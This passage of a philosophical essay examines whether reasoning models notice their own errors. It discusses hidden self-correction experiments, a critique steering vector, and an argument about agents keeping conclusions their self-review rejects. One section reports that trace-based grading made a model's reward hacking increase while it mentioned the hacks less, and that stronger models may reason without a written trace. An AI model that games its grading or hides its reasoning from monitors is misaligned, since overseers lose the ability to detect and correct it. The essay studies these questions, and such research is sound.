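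d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, counted changes of strategy instead of changes of answer. They trained small models on crossword clues, mathematics problems and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a jam. GPT-4o then looked through more than a million traces for places where a model announced a change of mind and took a different approach. It found them in 6.31 per cent of traces, and they did not become more common with training. For the smallest model, 2.57 per cent of traces with such a change ended in the right answer, against 16.44 per cent of the others.

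That comparison makes second thoughts look worse than they are, because most of them occurred in Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved anyway. In mathematics alone, accuracy was 14.4 per cent with second thoughts and 32.7 per cent without, and the gap shrank to about 8 points when d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro adjusted for the difficulty of each problem. The remaining gap need not mean that second thoughts do harm, since a model may be more likely to write "wait" when it is already struggling. Prompting the model to reconsider every answer raised its accuracy in mathematics from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent.

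This method relies mostly on cues such as "wait" and "actually", so it can only find changes of mind that a model writes down, and d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that they may have missed others.

### Janet's eggs

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found many cases in which models correct an error without writing the correction down. Models rarely recover from their own errors in ordinary traces, so Phan and colleagues inserted errors. For each problem, GPT-5 wrote the beginning of a plausible trace, made a mistake in an early calculation and stopped. The model under test then continued the trace from this prefill. Phan and colleagues took the problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and the harder MATH500, and named the altered sets GSM8K-Error and MATH500-Error.

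In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted text adds three and four and gets six. R1-32B, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, then subtracts six from 16 and ends its trace by concluding that Janet makes $20 a day. In its answer to the user, it adds three and four again, gets seven and correctly says $18, without mentioning the earlier error.

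Phan and colleagues call this hidden self-correction. The model gives the right sum in its answer but shows no sign of having noticed the wrong one. On GSM8K-Error, R1-32B and two smaller models of the same kind gave the right answer after a trace with a wrong conclusion in 55 to 78 per cent of cases. They corrected the error within the trace in fewer than 6 per cent. On MATH500-Error, they corrected it silently in 41 to 59 per cent.

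Qwen3-4B was much more open about its corrections. It openly corrected the error in its trace in 42.7 per cent of cases on GSM8K-Error and 81.9 per cent on MATH500-Error. It corrected the error silently in 20.1 per cent of cases on GSM8K-Error. It is the smallest of the four models, so open correction doesn't require a larger model. Open correction probably depends more on how each model learned to write its traces.

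Silent correction almost disappeared when no errors were inserted. At most 1.9 per cent of runs combined a wrong trace with a right answer. But most traces were right to begin with, so a fairer measure is the share of wrong traces that led to a right answer. That share was about 11 per cent for the smallest R1 model on GSM8K, and 9 per cent or less everywhere else. Phan and colleagues conclude that the models do not use their ability to criticise unless an error has been inserted.

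There is a simpler explanation. R1-32B would rarely add three and four and get six, so it can correct that sum by redoing it. When it makes a mistake on its own, the problem is usually hard for it, and a second attempt will probably fail in the same way.

### Did the models notice the error?

A model that had memorised the right answer might give it without noticing any error. Both sets of problems are public and may have been in the models' training data. Phan and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 rewrite the GSM8K problems with new names and numbers. For example, a problem about Janet's eggs became one about Carlos, who has 30 oranges, keeps six, squeezes eight and sells the rest for $1 each.

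A model might also ignore its trace and solve the problem from scratch when it writes the answer. Some runs tested for this by hiding the question, so that the model had only the faulty trace to work from, and others by making the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". In another variation, the trace ended immediately after the false sum. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems on which each model silently corrected the error.

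| Model | Trace continues after the false sum | Trace ends at the false sum | Question hidden | Answer begins "Based on my thinking above" | Rewritten problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1 | 80.5 | 12.1 | 12.2 | 48.7 |
| R1-8B | 55.1 | 67.3 | 41.4 | 31.6 | 68.5 |
| R1-14B | 77.4 | 77.6 | 62.0 | 55.3 | 71.2 |
| R1-32B | 74.0 | 80.1 | 66.8 | 62.6 | 71.6 |

The rewritten problems are good evidence against memorisation, because no model could have seen the problem about Carlos's oranges before. Hiding the question is a weaker test, because the trace for the Janet problem repeats every number in the question, so R1-32B could still redo the whole calculation. This test rules out a model that ignores its trace, but not one that takes the numbers from the trace and redoes the arithmetic without detecting any error.

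The other results suggest that the answer depends on both the trace and a fresh calculation. Every model corrected fewer errors when its answer had to begin by deferring to the trace. The models generally corrected more errors when the trace stopped before building on the false sum, although the difference was negligible for R1-14B. A written conclusion of $20 seems to make the model more likely to answer $20, but the fresh calculation often outweighs it.

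A written review can even miss an error that the model silently corrects. When Phan and colleagues added "Wait" to Janet's trace, R1-32B wrote that something didn't seem right, but it rechecked its work starting from the same six eggs and confirmed the $20. It then gave the correct answer, $18.

### The critique vector

To find out what happens inside a model during a silent correction, Phan and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same question. One run had an inserted error and a wrong trace, the other had neither, and both ended in the right answer. They averaged the activations over the words of each answer and subtracted one average from the other:

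critique vector = average over questions of (activations with the error − activations without it)

They then worked out which words the vector would make each model more likely to write. These included "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually" for Qwen3-4B, and "Wait", "however" and the Chinese for "but actually" for R1-32B.

Like Lindsey, Phan and colleagues added their vector to a model's activations as it ran:

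new activations = old activations + α × critique vector

Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K-Error rose from 77 to nearly 90 per cent with α at 1 and fell to just over 50 per cent with α at −1. Adding the vector also helped models find mistakes in solutions they had not written. On one set of difficult mathematical solutions, each model found about 5 per cent more of the errors. In one example, R1-32B checked a calculation containing 7 + 2 + 20 = 30 and wrote that it looked correct. With the vector added, it wrote "hold on!" and gave the right figure, 29.

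The critique vector does more than push the model towards words of disagreement. When Phan and colleagues instead added the model's representation of the word "wrong", the effects were small and inconsistent. On problems without inserted errors, the critique vector helped only a little. It raised R1-32B's score on MATH500 from 94.3 to 95.0 per cent, and in a few cases it slightly lowered a model's score.

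These results are good evidence that the vector makes models more likely to find errors, but weaker evidence that it represents the model noticing that 3 + 4 = 6 is false. The activations come from the words of the answer, which contradicts the trace in one run of each pair and agrees with it in the other, so the vector may instead represent contradiction between the two. One would expect words such as "however" wherever a text contradicts what came before.

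The vector might also reflect only the presence of a faulty trace. To check, Phan and colleagues trained a classifier to tell silent corrections from ordinary runs, then tested it on runs in which the model left the error uncorrected and answered wrongly. It classed 64 to 68 per cent of these failures as corrections. It almost never made this mistake with ordinary runs, so it must have been responding partly to the faulty trace. Ordinary runs are a better comparison than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, which Phan and colleagues use.

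They then trained a second classifier only on runs with faulty traces. It distinguished corrections from failures with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K, so faulty traces alone don't explain the difference. But the classifier may have learned to recognise whether an answer departs from its trace, as corrected answers do and failed ones usually don't.

### What someone reading the trace would miss

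If a model corrects an error between its trace and its answer, the trace doesn't contain everything that led to the answer. Someone reviewing R1-32B's trace would find the false sum and reasonably reject the conclusion of $20, but wouldn't learn why the model answered $18. The model would have the same problem if it reread its trace to find out how it had reached its answer. It would be assessing steps that its answer doesn't rest on, so it would fail the condition of actual reasons.

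A trace can also look better than the reasoning behind it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run in which the grading put pressure on the model's trace. Terms associated with reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task) became 61 per cent less frequent, but signs of it in the solutions increased by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

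Traces may become less complete even without such pressure. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that were better at predicting text before their later training were also better at reasoning without a written trace. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence of this relationship. Stronger models therefore probably do more of their reasoning, and perhaps more of their correcting, without writing it down. But the trace still matters, since the models Phan and colleagues tested seldom departed from it unless it contained an inserted error.

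### Recalculation or unreported review

Suppose a clerk copies out a bill from a rough draft that adds three and four to get six, and she writes seven. She may have done the sum herself and never compared her result with the draft, or she may have noticed the error and not thought it worth mentioning. The copy is the same either way, but she reviewed the draft only in the second case.

R1-32B may be like the clerk who just adds. It writes seven because three and four make seven, so it responds to a reason, but it never assesses the step in its trace. Burge's account allows for this, as it does for the dog that stops digging for its bone. On this reading, silent correction is reasoning, often good reasoning, but not critical reasoning.

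It is also possible that the model reviews its trace without reporting it. Burge's argument is about what thinkers judge, not what they say, and people often correct themselves without comment. The critique vector gives this reading some support. It comes from runs in which the models corrected errors silently, yet adding it made R1-32B object openly to a mistake in a calculation it was checking. Phan and colleagues also found that adding "Wait" turned many silent corrections on GSM8K into open ones. The silence may be a matter of style, since a model trained to give users clear, correct answers has little reason to point out a slip in its trace.

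The first reading is more likely, at least for sums as easy as Janet's. Redoing the arithmetic would be enough to produce the silent corrections in these experiments. The vector might reflect a conflict between the old sum and the new one without any judgement about which is wrong.

Asking the model whether it noticed the error would not show whether it had noticed while writing the answer, because it could find the two sums in its context and compare them. Researchers could instead block its access to the trace once it had written its answer, keep the activations it had stored over the answer, and then ask whether its reasoning had contained a mistake. They would need to compare runs with identical answers, only some of which followed a faulty trace. If the model could tell these runs apart, it would have to be using information it had registered while writing the answer. Phan and colleagues'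 classifiers suggest that the activations contain information of this kind, but not that the model can use it to assess its own reasoning.

Even if R1-32B reviewed the sum without reporting it, the review might not have been a first-person one. GPT-5 wrote the false sum, and R1-32B would almost certainly have answered seven if asked in a fresh session, so the sentence it corrected had probably never expressed a belief of its own. The critique vector also improved R1-32B's checking of solutions it had not written, which suggests an ability to check arithmetic, whoever wrote it.

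The $20 is more plausibly something the model believed, because the model worked it out itself, although from a premise someone else supplied. When it answers $18, it gives up its own conclusion. But it does so because the sum comes out differently the second time, and it would presumably reject $20 in a student's working for the same reason.

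## An agent that keeps a conclusion its own review rejects

R1-32B replaced $20 with $18 with no statement that its trace was wrong. An agent can also do the opposite and keep a conclusion after judging the reasoning behind it to be defective. Agolli argues that an AI agent can sometimes do better this way, even if its reviews of its own work are usually right.

In Agolli's example, a software agent examines a widely used code library. It traces how one function handles input from untrusted users and concludes that an attacker could use the function to run commands that the library should block. The agent's reasoning is sound. Before it files its report, an evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually defective. The evaluator doesn't point to any mistake, and this time the warning is wrong, but the agent can't know that. Its self-assessment, Agolli's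 term for the part of the agent that judges whether its conclusions are justified, accepts the warning. The agent still believes that the library has a flaw.

### Believing against one's own verdict

Philosophers use the Greek word *akrasia* for acting against one's own better judgement. Agolli defines epistemic akrasia, the same failing in belief, as believing a proposition while also believing that one's present evidence doesn't justify believing it.

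The agent has first-order evidence from the source code, which bears directly on whether the library has a flaw. It also has higher-order evidence from the warning, which bears on whether the agent reasoned well about the code. Someone who heard only the warning would learn nothing about the library.

An obvious rule is that such an agent should give up any belief it judges unjustified in its self-assessment. A developer could enforce the rule with a mechanism that automatically withdraws every rejected conclusion, which Agolli calls the veto. The veto goes further than a ban on akrasia, because an agent could obey the ban by dropping either the belief or the verdict. Grajner and Schmidt's *Defending the Enkratic Requirement* defends the ban against the claim that akratic beliefs can be rational.

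Philosophers disagree about whether the agent should drop the belief, the verdict, or neither. Many think a credible warning removes the justification the code provided, so the agent should drop the belief. Michael Titelbaum thinks nobody can be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires, so in this case the agent should drop the verdict. Others think the code can still justify the belief while the warning justifies the verdict, so the agent may keep both.

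### The case for deferring

The best defence of the veto holds regardless of who is right about this. If warnings are usually accurate and an agent can't tell which ones are misleading, it will do better to drop every conclusion it is warned about than to keep them all, because it will lose a few good conclusions and get rid of many bad ones.

Agolli finds this argument in the philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, who thinks that a belief can remain justified despite a misleading warning. She still criticises the person who keeps it, because a tendency to ignore credible warnings turns out badly across the situations in which it operates. It would be better to give up the belief only when the warning is accurate, but she thinks people can't normally have that tendency. Climbers, for example, would save time if they double-checked their equipment only when they had made a mistake with it, but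 they would have to be sensitive to mistakes they hadn't noticed.

Deferring also prevents what philosophers call bootstrapping, in which an agent dismisses a warning about its reliability by citing the conclusion that the warning called into question. If the agent could keep a belief while accepting that its evidence didn't support that belief, it could infer that the evidence was misleading in this case and dismiss any such warning on that basis.

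Agolli accepts the defence for agents that have only the warning to go on. But an AI agent may be sensitive to errors that its self-assessment cannot detect. Agolli distinguishes between the information a system contains, the information it uses when it keeps or abandons conclusions, and the information available to its self-assessment. An agent is *dissociated* if the process that keeps or abandons its conclusions uses an internal signal of whether its reasoning was sound, perhaps the confidence with which a model gave its answer, and its self-assessment cannot consult that signal. The self-assessment must also have no evidence of how reliable the agent was when it kept conclusions in the past.

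### A thousand warned cases

Agolli compares the possible policies in 1,000 cases where the agent has received a warning. The warnings are accurate nine times in ten, so 900 conclusions came from defective reasoning and 100 from sound reasoning. The agent gains one unit for keeping a sound conclusion, loses one for keeping a defective one, and scores nothing for giving up either kind.

The signal is present in 95 of the 100 sound cases and 45 of the 900 defective ones. The self-assessment can't use that signal but has its own cue, such as the disputed step passing a fallible check. It approves a conclusion when the cue is present and rejects it otherwise.

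| Signal | Cue | Sound | Defective | Agent, following the signal | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 38 | 1 | Keeps | Approves |
| Present | Absent | 57 | 44 | Keeps | Rejects |
| Absent | Present | 2 | 19 | Gives up | Approves |
| Absent | Absent | 3 | 836 | Gives up | Rejects |

An agent that gives up everything scores 0, and one that keeps everything scores 100 − 900 = −800. An agent that follows the signal keeps 95 sound and 45 defective conclusions and scores 95 − 45 = 50. If the self-assessment can overrule the signal, the agent keeps only the 39 conclusions in the first row and scores 38 − 1 = 37. The veto removes 44 defective conclusions, but it also removes 57 sound ones.

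The self-assessment is still right 920 times in 1,000, approving 40 sound conclusions and rejecting 880 defective ones. But most of its correct verdicts are about conclusions that the agent would have given up anyway. The veto makes a difference only in the 101 cases where the agent keeps a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of them. Its mistakes are concentrated in these cases because the agent keeps a rejected conclusion only when the signal is present, which is usually when the agent's reasoning was sound.

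This result depends heavily on the scoring. If keeping a defective conclusion lost 1.5 units instead of one, following the signal would score 27.5 and the veto 36.5. The veto does better when a defective conclusion loses more than 57/44, or about 1.3, times what a sound one gains. In security work, a false alarm might do less harm than a missed flaw, but in medicine a wrong diagnosis could easily do more harm than a right one does good. Agolli states that the example relies on equal weights and claims only that a case like this is possible.

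The self-assessment is still useful even though it shouldn't decide which conclusions the agent keeps. Suppose the agent also earns a unit for each sound conclusion it reports and loses one for each defective one, and can pay 0.2 units for a check that stops a defective report from going out. Checking the 39 conclusions that the self-assessment approves isn't worthwhile, because only one is defective. The 101 it rejects would earn 13 units unchecked and 36.8 checked. The agent therefore does best if it keeps all 140 conclusions and checks only the ones its self-assessment rejects.

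### Two conflicts that look alike

An agent that resists its own review may also be poorly informed. In another of Agolli's examples, an auditing agent concludes that a company paid an invoice twice because two entries in a ledger have the same identifier. Identifiers in this ledger aren't unique, and nothing else supports the conclusion. The agent correctly says so in its self-assessment but keeps the conclusion.

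Both agents believe something that their self-assessment rejects. The auditing agent should drop its conclusion, but the dissociated agent has a useful ability that the veto would switch off. A developer can't tell from the conflict alone which kind of agent they have. Agolli imagines two groups of 1,000 warned cases. In each, the self-assessment rejects everything and the agent keeps 140 conclusions. In one group, 95 of the 140 are sound, so the veto lowers the score from 50 to 0. In the other, only 45 are sound, so the veto raises the score from −50 to 0. A rule based only on who disagreed with whom, and how often, would treat both groups the same way.

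The same problem arises if developers reward an agent whenever its conclusions and self-assessments agree. The agent could earn the reward by reasoning better or by learning to approve whatever conclusions it keeps. Better self-assessment can even make disagreement more frequent. If the auditing agent had at first overlooked the problem with identifiers and its self-assessment then learned to spot it, the agent would disagree with itself more often until its conclusions improved too.

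Agolli therefore proposes that a negative verdict should prompt the agent to examine a conclusion but shouldn't automatically remove it. Before allowing automatic removal, developers would need evidence that the verdict improves the agent's judgement in cases where the two disagree. A defender of automatic removal could ask why the burden of proof should fall this way, since an agent that resists its reviews also needs evidence that its resistance is any good. The answer depends partly on whether real models have a signal like the one in the example.

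### What models have been shown to do

Agolli cites *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that models contain information about their errors that they don't report. Orgad and colleagues had four small models answer questions and trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell right answers from wrong ones. The probes worked best on the words that gave the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For one model answering trivia questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.74 when they asked the model whether its answer was true. The probe could also pick out correct answers that the model rarely gave. When they had the model answer each question 30 times and used the probe to choose among the answers, accuracy on some kinds of question rose by 30 to 40 points.

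The gap between 0.85 and 0.74 may exaggerate how much is hidden from the model, because the probe was trained on answers marked right or wrong, while the model was simply asked. The probes also transferred poorly to new kinds of tasks, where they rarely did better than a method that used only the probabilities the model gave its words.

The signal in Agolli's example also separates sound conclusions from defective ones much better than this probe does. A signal that was present in 85 per cent of sound cases and 15 per cent of defective ones would have an AUROC of 0.85. In the 1,000 warned cases, an agent relying on it would keep 85 sound conclusions and 135 defective ones and score −50, which is worse than deferring. A signal that varied in strength might still help if the agent kept only the conclusions where it was strongest.

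A model that contains such information may not use it. Agolli's evidence that models do use it comes from an experiment by Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told it that a second model had chosen the other one. The second model didn't exist, so they could claim any accuracy for it. They measured Gemma's confidence by the probability it had assigned to its first answer.

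When Gemma was told that its adviser was 50 per cent accurate, no better than a coin toss, it usually switched answers if its confidence had been below 0.77 and usually stayed if it had been above. For an adviser with 70 per cent accuracy, this threshold rose to 0.96. The sharp threshold appeared when Gemma's first answer was hidden from it, so it was answering the question again rather than holding on to a conclusion it could see. Contrary advice changed its mind in 85.0 per cent of cases when the first answer was hidden, but in 39.2 per cent when it was visible. Some of Gemma's resistance to contrary advice therefore came from seeing its own answer, not from having good reasons for it.

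There is also evidence that a model's internal confidence affects whether it commits to an answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models four-option questions and allowed them to abstain. Gemma 3 27B abstained less often when they altered its activations to raise its confidence, and more often when they lowered it. The confidence that models stated in words, in a separate step, also helped to predict whether they would abstain. This held for all four models in the main analysis, so their self-reports were at least partly connected to whatever drove their decisions.

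Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found a much wider gap. They offered models one point for a right answer and nothing for abstaining, and took away λ points for a wrong answer. A model with confidence c does best to answer only when

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 10, a model should therefore answer only if it is at least 91 per cent confident. But the models answered nearly every question, whether the penalty was 0.1 or 100. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. On a very hard exam, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67 per cent, yet with penalties of 10 or more its decisions matched the formula only about a quarter of the time.

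The two results on abstention are less contradictory than they look. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues told models to abstain if they saw no clearly correct answer, or gave them a threshold, whereas Wang, Zhou and colleagues left the models to work out a threshold from the penalty. Models may be able to act on their confidence even if they don't adjust to the penalty for a mistake. Wang, Zhou and colleagues also accept that a model's stated confidence may differ from its real confidence, which might fit its decisions better.

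Their work also gives the defender of deference some support. They took each model's stated confidence and applied the formula from outside, withdrawing answers that the model should not have given. This is much like a veto, and on the hard exam with high penalties it improved the scores of all ten models. GPT-5-mini's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.537 to −0.087. All ten would still have scored higher by never answering, several of them much higher, but the stated confidence they had ignored was a better guide than their own decisions. A veto can do harm in other settings. GPT-4 lost accuracy when it reviewed its answers to school mathematics problems, though its review in that experiment was poor.

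Agolli doesn't claim that any current system is dissociated. The experiments measured whether answers were correct, but the argument depends on a signal of whether the reasoning was sound. A model can reach a true conclusion by bad reasoning, or a false one by good reasoning from misleading information. No one has shown, either, that such a signal determines which conclusions a model keeps after a credible warning while remaining hidden from its self-assessment. Until someone does, it seems sensible for an agent to defer to a review with a good record, at least where mistakes would be serious. But developers shouldn't assume that the review is right when the agent resists it, and they could check a sample of those cases to find out.

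### "Or look for new grounds for it"

Under the condition of directness, a negative verdict immediately gives the thinker a reason to change the belief, but the thinker doesn't have to give it up. Agolli's agent therefore may not break the condition, although it appears to. In the example about guilt, Burge says it is normally reasonable to give up the belief "or look for new grounds for it". Elsewhere, he describes the verdict as a prima facie reason for "changing or supplementing" what is under review. Such a reason can be outweighed, and someone who supplements the grounds for a belief may end up keeping it.

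Burge's example also involves a stronger verdict, that the belief rests *entirely* on bad grounds. The software agent concludes only that its reasoning was probably defective, since the evaluator found no particular fault. After this weaker verdict, it makes sense to go back to the code.

If Martin's trusted accountant told him that his counts of the cash box were usually wrong, Martin might still believe that £200 was missing on Monday, but he would want to count again before he accused anyone. The agent that checks its disputed conclusions behaves similarly. The review's verdict affects it in a way that Burge allows, so keeping the belief does not by itself break the condition. An agent that kept its belief and did nothing about the verdict would be ignoring a reason it had.

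However, the checking must be able to affect the belief itself. In Agolli's scoring, the agent keeps the conclusion and uses it in its own work, and the check decides only whether to send the report. If the check showed that the reasoning was defective, the agent could protect other people by withholding the report while still relying on the conclusion itself. Burge requires that the verdict be a reason within the reviewed perspective, where the belief is held. A better-designed agent would use the check to decide whether to keep the conclusion, as well as whether to publish it.

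### One point of view or two

Sorgiovanni holds that a verdict has this force only within a single point of view, where a thinker's judgements about its own attitudes cannot be both reasonable and false. The self-assessment's verdict on the software agent is both reasonable and false, but this doesn't show that the agent lacks a single point of view. The verdict is wrong about whether the reasoning was good, and Sorgiovanni's guarantee covers only judgements about what the thinker believes and why. Martin's accountant could reasonably persuade him that he is bad at counting when he isn't, and Martin would still know what he believed about the cash box and why.

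The signal raises a harder problem because it may be one of the agent's grounds for its belief. Agolli thinks there is reason to count it as one if, for example, it comes from a learned check of particular steps in the inference. The self-assessment would then leave out one of the agent's reasons, just as Helen reviewed Martin's belief without knowing that he had seen Ruth take the money on the Sunday. Its verdict would fail the condition of actual reasons, and on Sorgiovanni's account it would come from a different point of view, so it wouldn't bear on the belief in the way Burge requires.

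Alternatively, the signal may be only a mechanism that tends to hold good conclusions in place. The self-assessment could then cover all the agent's reasons, and its verdict would apply to the belief. An agent that kept its conclusion without looking for new grounds would then resemble Gertler's detached juror, whose belief persists despite his own verdict against it, except that the agent's resistance is right slightly more often than not. The agent would be unreasonable by its own standards, although giving in would make it less accurate.

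The dissociated agent therefore has either two points of view or a belief that doesn't respond properly to the agent's verdict. So a system could correct itself very well and still not be a critical reasoner in Burge's sense. This doesn't affect Agolli's advice to developers, which is about what design makes fewer mistakes and applies even if the agent is really two processes.

A sceptic might doubt that either process has beliefs, since a language model could write "the function can be exploited" and then "my analysis does not justify that" just because it had received two different prompts. Agolli answers that attitudes should play a lasting role in what the agent does. If the agent believes that the library has a flaw, it should use that claim as a premise, not just a hypothesis. If it judges the claim unjustified, that judgment should affect how it qualifies its report and whether it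 asks for a check.

Agolli proposes two interventions to test whether the agent has two separate attitudes. Researchers would first change the signal while leaving the warning alone, and check whether the agent's decision to keep its conclusion changed while its self-assessment stayed the same. They would then change the evaluator's record while leaving the signal alone, and check whether only the self-assessment changed. If both happened, the agent would have two states with separate grounds, rather than one state that it expresses inconsistently.

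But this result would also be evidence against there being a single point of view. As Gertler reads Burge, two attitudes belong to one perspective only if there is an immediate, rationally necessary connection between them. If a belief and a verdict each respond only to their own evidence, they look more like the attitudes of two colleagues. Causal independence wouldn't prove that there are two perspectives, because the connection Burge has in mind concerns what is reasonable, and the detached juror is still one person even though his belief doesn't respond to his verdict. Still, the juror knows why he came to believe that the defendant was guilty, whereas the self-assessment in Agolli's example can't identify everything that keeps the agent's belief in place.

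Developers could let the self-assessment consult the signal. It would then approve all 140 conclusions, because the reasoning behind the disputed ones is sound in 57 cases out of 101. This would remove the conflict without losing any sound conclusions. The conflict would also disappear if the self-assessment learned from past cases how often the agent had been right to keep a disputed conclusion. This wouldn't be bootstrapping, because the record would come from comparing the agent's decisions with the facts. Agolli adds that the self-assessment should keep its own checks, or it would repeat whatever the agent had decided.

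These two repairs would give the agent different kinds of self-knowledge. Helen could learn Martin's record of holding out as well as he could, so an agent that relied on its own record would know itself only as an observer does. Access to the signal would be closer to what Burge describes, because the self-assessment would draw on the same state that sustains the belief. Burge would probably still count this as inner observation if the signal could mislead a self-assessment that was working perfectly.
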